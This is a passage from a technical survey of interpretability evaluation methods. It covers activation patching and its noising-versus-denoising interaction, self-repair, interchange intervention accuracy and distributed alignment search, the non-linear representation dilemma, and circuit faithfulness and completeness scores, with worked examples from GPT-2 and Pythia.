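So NIE = PIE + INT. The component is worth 3 when the other routes carry clean information and 1 when they don't. Dividing by the total effect of 8 gives it 37.5% of the behaviour by noising and 12.5% by denoising, and both figures are correct answers to their own question. (Readers of older work should note that Judea Pearl, who introduced the NIE, gave that name to the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE.)

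Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows through the component alone. That interpretation depends on which prompt counts as clean. If a researcher swaps the two prompts and reverses the logit difference to match, the 3 and the 1 also swap, and the interaction becomes −2. The choice of clean prompt is arbitrary for "key" and "keys", so neither number is a better measure of the component's own effect.

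The decomposition also applies to the unequal swap effects that Solinsky and Pakhomov found for a plural feature in Pythia-70M. With the plural sentence as the clean prompt, the 64% shift is the NIE and the 21% shift is the PIE, so the interaction is roughly 43% of the total effect. The feature could produce an interaction of that size by working together with other plural features, but this result doesn't rule out a singular default.

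### When the interaction is small

A component and its bypass both add to the residual stream. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that later layers apply to the stream to produce the logit difference. If $\Psi$ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs), $\delta_M$ changes the logit difference by the same amount whether or not the bypass also changes by $\delta_B$. The NIE and PIE are therefore equal, and the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

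Real networks are not affine, because their attention, MLP and normalisation steps all bend the response. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ (its curvature), averaged over the region between the four runs. Take a stream with one number and let $\Psi(z) = z^2$. If the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2 to a starting value of 0, the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. If both changes double, it is 36 − 4 − 16 + 0 = 16. With constant curvature, then, the interaction grows with the product of the two distances. In a real network the curvature varies, so distance sets an upper limit and the interaction can stay well below it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly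 in proportion to the distance.

They then ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names. The correlation was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a task where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than a given one. It was much lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

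The agreement result is reassuring for experiments like the one with "key" and "keys", but only about how the heads rank, because two rankings can match perfectly even when the sizes of the effects differ.

Interactions are also rare in some models that researchers use to validate their methods. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component. A method that ranks components well in these models may do worse in a trained network.

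### How important heads come to look unimportant

In the IOI circuit, the head with the largest PIE is L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), a Name Mover. Copying its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, because the interaction is −2.28. When the 144 heads are ranked by how much corrupting them lowers the logit difference, L9H9 falls from first to twelfth and another Name Mover, L9H6, falls from second to 142nd. Corrupting L9H6 improves the model's performance on average, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that the head is harmful.

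Wang and colleagues found backup heads that contribute more once the Name Movers are removed. Four of these behave much like Name Movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that they rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Ablating the Name Movers made almost no difference to the noising effects of three of the four. Those effects should have risen under the obvious explanation, that the Name Movers compensate when one of these heads is noised. The noising effect of a different backup head, L10H2, did rise, from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction in the intact model was small. A negative interaction shows that a head matters less when the other routes are clean, but it doesn't show which component compensates for the head.

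Denoising misses other heads that contribute to the logit difference, such as L5H5, which helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Corrupting L5H5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08, the second-largest effect of any head, but restoring it in the corrupted run adds only 0.02. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the heads that depend on L5H5 have no repetition to act on.

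Self-repair is the more general finding that the rest of a network partly makes up for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after researchers ablate one attention layer, a later one appears to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads. They calculated a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components, then replaced that output with one from unrelated text. If the direct effect was 0.5 but the logit fell by only 0.2, the network repaired 0.3. On a million tokens of ordinary text, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect.

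Some of this repair happens without a backup component. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the size shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. It affects a logit difference less than a single logit, because a difference of 3 would rise by only 0.06.

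Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that compensating components switch on after an ablation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, each of which has one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, they varied it with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite prompt. They model the contribution of a later component $r$ as a straight line:

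$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −0.5 in the normal run, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 1.5 when it is reversed. Its coefficient $\gamma_r$ is the same in all three cases. The contribution rises under ablation because the signal that the component was opposing is gone. An experimenter who compared only the first two values would wrongly report that the component had started compensating for the lost signal.

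Ahmad and colleagues fitted such lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them on two intermediate doses they had held back. The lines predicted the results fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't establish that the response is exactly straight, since another smooth curve could pass through the same few points and the fit fails beyond a dose of −1. The components were also a selected group, chosen for their links to words for truth and falsehood.

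Replacing an activation with zero or with its average removes a different amount of the signal on each prompt, so two experiments that ablate the same component may change it in quite different ways. A small change in logit difference may mean that the component does little, that the ablation removed little of its signal, or that other components that normally counteract the signal did so less when it fell.

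### Which feature did the patch carry?

If the patch has not simply damaged the model, a large change in logit difference shows that the patched site carries something that matters for this pair of prompts. The researcher has to look at how the prompts differ to say what it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, lists patching correlated variables together among the main risks of the method.

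Suppose the base prompt is "The key next to the counter" and the source prompt is "The keys next to the counters". The researcher patches the final position after a middle layer and gets a recovery of 0.60. The activation may carry the grammatical number of the subject or of the nearest noun. Both nouns are singular in the base prompt and plural in the source prompt, so a model that uses either one could produce the same three logit differences. Collecting a thousand more pairs in which both nouns change would make the average more precise but would not separate the two explanations.

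Patching from a different source prompt, "The keys next to the counter", would distinguish an activation that carries only the subject's number from one that carries only the nearest noun's number. The first should still push the model towards "are", while the second should leave it at "is". Each new pair of prompts can rule out a feature as the explanation only if it varies that feature separately from the others.

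The same dependence on prompts limits what a small change in logit difference shows. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country, because the latter have much the same activations in both runs. Zhang and Nanda saw this effect in the IOI circuit. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they found only one of the three Name Movers using the logit difference. When they changed the earlier two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of their method.

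A score can also improve because the intervention changed something that the score does not measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) examines a technique for improving models' mathematics in many languages. The technique estimates which directions in the middle layers carry the language of the text and suppresses them, on the theory that they interfere with reasoning. The score here is the share of correct answers, but the inference has the same form as in patching: the score rose, so the intervention must have acted on the intended variable.

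On school problems in eleven languages, the version with the highest accuracy raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 62.80% to 65.75%, but the share of responses in the language of the question fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.62% to 53.82%. The accuracy score did not reflect this drop because it counted correct answers in any language.

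Punglia and colleagues then translated only the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt, without changing the activations. Accuracy rose by 1.78 points with English examples and by 3.42 points with Chinese examples, and most responses were again in a different language from the question. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require removing any interference from the middle layers. The suppression also hadn't removed the language information it targeted. In a separate test on four models, new probes trained on activations without the suppressed directions still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

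One narrower edit, which suppressed a single direction, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.62% to 64.22%. Punglia and colleagues selected this edit from 37 configurations using the same problems they evaluated it on, and they say the gain needs confirmation on new problems.

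## What does a high interchange intervention accuracy show?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patches on which the network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a patched activation carries the grammatical number of the subject or of the nearest noun can write each explanation as an algorithm, work out which answer it predicts for each patch, and calculate the IIA of each algorithm.

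The score is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a small algorithm is a correct simplification of a network. The algorithm must give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, and it must also predict what the network does when someone changes the network's internal state.

### From an algorithm to a prediction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes $(a+b)+c$ in two steps. The researcher writes this as a high-level causal model with one intermediate variable, $s = a+b$, and the output $s+c$, then aligns $s$ with part of an activation, say ten dimensions of the residual stream after layer 5.

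The researcher then intervenes on both the algorithm and the network. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), $s$ is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. Setting $s$ to 9 in the algorithm's base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, they copy the ten dimensions from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If the ten dimensions carry only $a$, the network should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if they carry nothing relevant, it should still output 6.

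The researcher repeats this for $n$ pairs of a base $x_i$ and a source $x_i'$. Let $\hat{y}(x_i, x_i')$ be the network's top answer after the patch and $y(x_i, x_i')$ the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i, x_i') = y(x_i, x_i')\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the ideal that this score approximates. An algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ abstracts a network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets variables $I$ to values $i$,

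$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers also use a graded version called approximate abstraction. An IIA of 90% means the algorithm correctly predicts the outcome of nine in ten patches across the chosen pairs. The score doesn't show where the algorithm goes wrong. The failures may be scattered, or they may include every sentence with a negation.

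The chance level depends on the task. Random answers score 50% on a balanced true-or-false task but close to 0 on three-number addition. A patch that does nothing also counts as correct whenever the swap should leave the answer unchanged. In a subject-verb agreement task, if the two prompts' subjects are both singular or both plural in half of the pairs, a model that always gets the verb right would score 50% even if the patch did nothing.

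IIA counts only the top answer. In the earlier example with "key" and "keys", a patch that raised the logit difference from −2 to 0.1 would count as a full success and one that raised it to −0.1 would count as a failure, although the first recovers 42% of the gap and the second 38%. IIA handles damage better than the logit difference, because a patch that made every token equally likely would not make "are" the top answer.

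### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the base numbers and $a'$ and $b'$ the first two source numbers. The predicted answer is $a' + b' + c$ if the intervention replaces the sum $a + b$, and $a' + b + c$ if it replaces only the first number. These predictions differ by $b' - b$, so they are always the same if the second number is 2 in every prompt. With source (4, 2, 6) and $c = 3$, both are 9. An IIA of 100% would then fit both hypotheses equally well.

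Partial overlap causes a milder form of the same problem. If $b$ is the same in base and source for 90% of pairs, a network that carries only $a$ at the patched site still gets 90% interchange intervention accuracy when tested against the hypothesis that the site carries $a+b$.

Even the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) separates fewer hypotheses than it seems to. Every number rises by 3, so any single number predicts 9 and any two of them predict 12. A source whose numbers differ from the base by unequal amounts does better:

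| What the patch carries | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 2, 6) | Source (4, 7, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| $b$ | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| $c$ | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 12 | 9 | 21 |

Researchers can make such a table before using the network, because every entry comes from the algorithms alone. They can then keep the pairs for which the rival algorithms make different predictions.

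No choice of source can show whether the site stores the sum $a+b$ or the two numbers separately, because copying the whole site gives the same answer in both cases (14 in the last column). Telling them apart requires a second intervention on only part of the site. If the site stores $a$ and $b$ separately, copying some part of it should replace $a$ alone and give 9, but no part can do this if the site stores only the sum.

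### How distributed alignment search trains a rotation

The researcher also has to find the right part of the activation. A variable need not occupy its own neurons, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network of two hidden neurons that computes whether both of its inputs are 1:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The input $(x_1, x_2) = (0, 1)$ gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is false. The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is true. Replacing the variable for $x_1$ in the base (0, 1) with its value from the source (1, 1) should make the output true. But copying $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is still false. Rotating the two hidden values by −20° recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying $x_1$ from the source and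 rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + UU^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This replaces the base run's values along those directions and keeps everything else. The training label for each pair is the algorithm's predicted answer. Gradient descent adjusts the directions until the patched network gives the labels a high probability, while the network's weights stay fixed. The version of DAS in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains only the $k$ directions rather than the full rotation, which saves computation.

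The labels come from the hypothesis, so DAS finds the directions that best produce the answers the hypothesis predicts. It searches a large space, since a full rotation of a 768-number activation has 294,528 free parameters. Geiger and colleagues also report IIA on the training pairs and take the best of three runs, so their scores are weaker evidence about new inputs than about the examples they used.

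Their first experiment used a task whose answer is true if two pairs of objects both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. In a small trained network, DAS reached 100% in the first layer for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately, while the best alignment that used whole neurons reached 73%. A rival algorithm, in which the intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near chance (50%). The contrast between the two algorithms is more informative than the 100% alone, since both solve the task perfectly.

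A perfect score meant something different in the second experiment. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, as with "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But an algorithm that stored only the identity of the first word also reached 96%. When they trained a second rotation inside the subspace, they found a part that carried word identity with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace held both words, and later layers could still compute the relation between them. The same test on the equality network reached only 51%, so that network seemed to store the relation itself.

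Wu, Geiger and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to copy. On a task where Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two limits, they found a good match between the model and an algorithm that checks each limit separately. They used rotations, as the earlier work did, so the study left open what results a more flexible map would give.

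### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A patch can produce every predicted answer and still transfer far more information than the value of the variable in question. RAVEL, a dataset of questions about entities that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this. An intervention must change one attribute to its value in the source run and leave the other attributes as they were. If the base prompt is about Paris, the source prompt is about Tokyo and the target attribute is the continent, the patched model should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French.

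Copying the entire activation fails this test because it moves all the attributes together. If half of the questions ask about the target attribute and half about other attributes, a complete swap of Paris for Tokyo scores 50%. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores close to that for whole-state patching in two language models. At the best layer, whole-state patching scored between 53% and 62% on a city's country, continent and language, and DAS scored between 64% and 85%.

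On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, whole-state patching matched DAS. For the variable that holds the chosen answer, its IIA at the best layer was at least 99% in all three models, compared with 95% to 100% for DAS. A high IIA for a learned subspace means little when copying the whole state does just as well. RAVEL's requirement makes IIA more informative, but only about the attributes the dataset tests. A subspace for "continent" that also carried a city's population would pass if the dataset had no questions about population.

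### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Any invertible function qualifies. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition empty. Under five assumptions, a suitable map gives a perfect IIA for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task:

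1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, provided that the arithmetic is exact.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it. A few rare tokens in a large vocabulary may violate this, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce nearly all of them.
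4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare dimension in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works by hiding a look-up table in the map. Different inputs have different activations, so a map can give each input its own code number and write that number into every coordinate. In the addition network, for example, the base (1, 2, 3) might become (17, 17) and the source (4, 5, 6) might become (42, 42). If the first coordinate is meant to hold $a+b$, patching it from the source into the base gives (42, 17).

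No ordinary run produces (42, 17), so the map's author can choose which activation it turns back into. An activation on which the network answers 12 supports the hypothesis that the first coordinate holds $a+b$, and one on which the network answers 9 supports the rival hypothesis that the coordinate holds only $a$. Each mixed code identifies both inputs, so the author can look up the answer that either hypothesis predicts for every pair, and both hypotheses score 100%. The assumption that the network solves the task matters only for unmixed codes such as (17, 17), because the map must turn these back into the original activation, on which the network gives its ordinary answer.

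A rotation doesn't allow this. Once its effect on enough ordinary activations is known, linearity determines its effect on every mixture of them.

### Testing maps on networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing flexibility and measured IIA on held-out pairs. The identity maps left the activation unchanged and selected individual neurons. The linear maps were the rotations used in DAS, but could also include reflections. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks whose every step can be undone.

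On the equality task, IIA with linear maps was high in the first layer and much lower in the last, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. A RevNet also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights, whereas rotations had stayed at chance on small untrained networks.

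The RevNets still did not achieve all that the theorem shows is possible. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with all three types of map, although further tests suggested that the activations contain that identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the RevNet's limited capacity. A low score with a non-linear map is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a variable.

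The language-model experiments used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with models of every size tested. IIA was perfect in all the models before training, and lower in the fully trained versions of the two smallest.

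The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but these results include an untrained model, which cannot identify the indirect object. The map must have supplied that part of the computation, so these results are the clearest evidence that a high IIA need not reflect an algorithm the network runs.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA from the start, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The IIA of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

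Testing on new names exposed the problem, because interchange intervention accuracy was low when the training and test prompts had no names in common. Random splits had hidden this because the same names appeared in both sets. Researchers can easily add this check, but passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, since a flexible map might learn a rule that works for new names too.

### What could justify a restricted map?

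If unrestricted maps make IIA meaningless, researchers have to restrict them and justify the restriction on grounds outside the experiment. Using identity maps means assuming that each variable has its own neurons, and using rotations means assuming the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each variable along its own set of directions. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to believe this hypothesis, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they offer no principled way to weigh the two. Researchers who trained probes also argued for years about how complex a probe should be, without reaching agreement.

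The architecture gives some support for linear maps. Attention heads and MLP layers both start by taking weighted sums of the normalised residual stream, so they can immediately read information stored along a direction. They can also combine several directions non-linearly afterwards, so linear storage is convenient but not necessary.

Past findings also favour linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most searches have used linear maps, which would miss such a variable. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store causal variables non-linearly. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These shapes need several dimensions, but they don't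 rule out DAS, because a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains a circle.

The training curves in Pythia support the same conclusion, since the linear map's IIA followed the model's ability and the RevNet's did not. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they cannot formalise it. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the answer. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesised variable, and that more expressive maps increase this risk.

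*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the map further, allowing only linear maps that cannot enlarge a vector, but notes that even a fixed network and algorithm can have several valid alignments. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three safeguards to reduce the problem, without claiming that they eliminate it: giving each variable a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once.

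There is no settled rule for how complex the map can be, so it helps to know the simplest map that achieves a given score. If copying a few neurons gives an IIA of 95%, the map itself can have contributed little to the score. An eight-layer RevNet can contribute so much that it reaches the same score on a Pythia model that hasn't been trained.

### Higher scores from non-linear training

The causal-variable track of *MIB* lets researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. An entrant submits an invertible map, its inverse, and a list of the dimensions that hold the variable. The organisers swap those dimensions between prompts and measure how often the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. They call the result faithfulness, but it is IIA, and its formula differs from the one for circuit faithfulness.

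One team entered two extensions of DAS in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used this benchmark. The first, which Arad and colleagues call the non-linear featurizer, passes the features through a small MLP and a tanh function, which squashes large values. The second, the orthogonal version, uses only the tanh. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers and types of prompt pair. A dash means no result.

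| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent (RAVEL) | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country (RAVEL) | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language (RAVEL) | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Chosen answer (multiple choice) | 94 | – | 95 |
| Position of the answer (multiple choice) | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carried digit (addition) | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains are large on RAVEL, small on multiple choice and absent for the carried digit. Arad and colleagues cite the theorem to warn that an expressive map may find features that are not in the model. They call for further checks on whether the model uses the features these methods found.

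The results don't fit very well with the most pessimistic reading, that the gains come from extra flexibility. If they did, the version with the MLP should have done better than the one without it, but the two score almost the same on RAVEL. RAVEL is also harder to pass through flexibility alone than a test of one attribute, because the map has to leave the other attributes unchanged. A flexible enough map could still learn to leave them unchanged, since the theorem places no limit on the algorithm the map has to imitate.

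The non-linear version's higher score may have another explanation. Arad and colleagues state that this version applies its MLP only during training. If what remains afterwards is a rotation, the theorem about unrestricted maps does not apply to it, and its higher score means that ordinary DAS had failed to find the best rotation. The remaining doubts would then be the ones that already apply to rotations.

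A test on new names or cities would help decide between these explanations. The private test set for *MIB*'s indirect object task already uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. The map of Sutter and colleagues failed under a similar condition, but the team did not enter that task.

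## What do faithfulness and completeness scores show?

Faithfulness and completeness scores test the claim that a particular circuit carries out a whole task, whereas interchange intervention accuracy tests a claim about one variable at one site. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Completeness has two definitions, which can give different results for the same circuit.

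### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for evaluating a 26-head circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56.

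Duplicate Token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it stops the Name Movers from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. The rest of the circuit consists of the Negative Name Movers, the backup heads and a few heads that detect the repetition in another way.

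Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore a claim about which attention heads matter when the MLP layers are intact.

To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each sentence template, which preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit and $F(X)$ the average logit difference when only the components in $X$ are intact. A circuit is faithful if

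$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness, in this original sense, requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from both should leave them with similar scores, so that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. A toy model shows why this matters. Head U detects the repeated name, head A uses U's signal to copy the correct name, and head D does A's job only when A is missing. The logit difference is 4 if U and either A or D are working, and 0 otherwise. The circuit {U, A} is perfectly faithful. But removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model stays at 4 because D takes over. The gap of 4 reveals that the circuit lacks D.

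Minimality means that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some subset $K$ of the other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the circuit {U, A, D}, removing D alone changes nothing, but removing it after A lowers the score from 4 to 0. D therefore belongs in the circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that faithfulness takes one measurement, whereas completeness and minimality require a search through possible circuits. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or look for those with the worst scores. Wang and colleagues found that their circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but that their own circuit still failed the hardest tests.

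### Completeness as a ratio

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replaced the search with a single measurement. They built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M from sparse autoencoder features. For a measure $m$, such as logit difference, they define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

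Here $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every component ablated. Subtracting it gives the circuit no credit for performance that would remain without any information about the particular prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas and describes a perfect circuit as having faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

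Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 1.9 for the model without the circuit. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.3-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.80, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1.9-0.5}{4.0-0.5} = 0.40.$$

The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, but much of the behaviour remains without it. Someone who reported only the 0.80 might conclude that the model depends on this circuit for four fifths of its performance, but removing the circuit reduces performance by only three fifths.

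The ratio corresponds to one case of the original test, in which $K$ is the whole circuit. Nothing then remains of $C \setminus K$, so the gap becomes $|m(\emptyset) - m(M \setminus C)|$, which is the size of the ratio's numerator. The ratio doesn't test other choices of $K$. In the toy model, removing the circuit {U, A} leaves D without the signal it needs, so the logit difference is 0 and the circuit gets a perfect completeness score even though it lacks D.

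A low completeness score is also easy to obtain. The circuit {U} scores 0 because the model can't do the task without U, but its faithfulness is also 0 because U alone can't do the task. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few features from their circuits eliminated the model's performance on agreement. A low score shows only that a circuit contains something the task depends on, not that it contains everything the task uses.

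Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, but the circuit that Marks and colleagues examined feature by feature, for sentences with a relative clause, had a faithfulness of 0.21. They had set a high threshold for including features, which kept the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it. Their description of the circuit may be accurate, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

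### Scores above 1

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 1, so that the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when everything is ablated. A circuit of only the helpful heads has a faithfulness of 5/4 = 1.25. It outperforms the full model on the task, but explains the model's behaviour less well than a circuit that includes the opposing heads. Wang and colleagues kept the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, and suspect that these heads help the model hedge against mistakes.

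*MIB* notes that researchers use faithfulness for two different aims: finding the components that improve performance, and finding all the components that affect it. It gives each aim its own measure. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a discovery method returns when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's connections, and $f$ its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

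$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. A faithfulness of 1.25 raises CPR, but it counts as an error of 0.25 under CMD, the same as a faithfulness of 0.75. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines.

These areas rate a discovery method across circuit sizes, so researchers can compare methods without choosing one size. But the areas depend mostly on large circuits, because sizes from 20% to 100% of the connections make up four fifths of the range. A method whose circuits jump from a faithfulness of 0 to 1 between 0.5% and 1% of the connections has a CMD of about 0.01, compared with about 0.03 if the jump comes between 2% and 5%. A small difference in CMD can therefore correspond to a fivefold difference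 in circuit size. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the connections, its CMD is about 0.75, which is roughly what random circuits score.

### How the ablation changes the score

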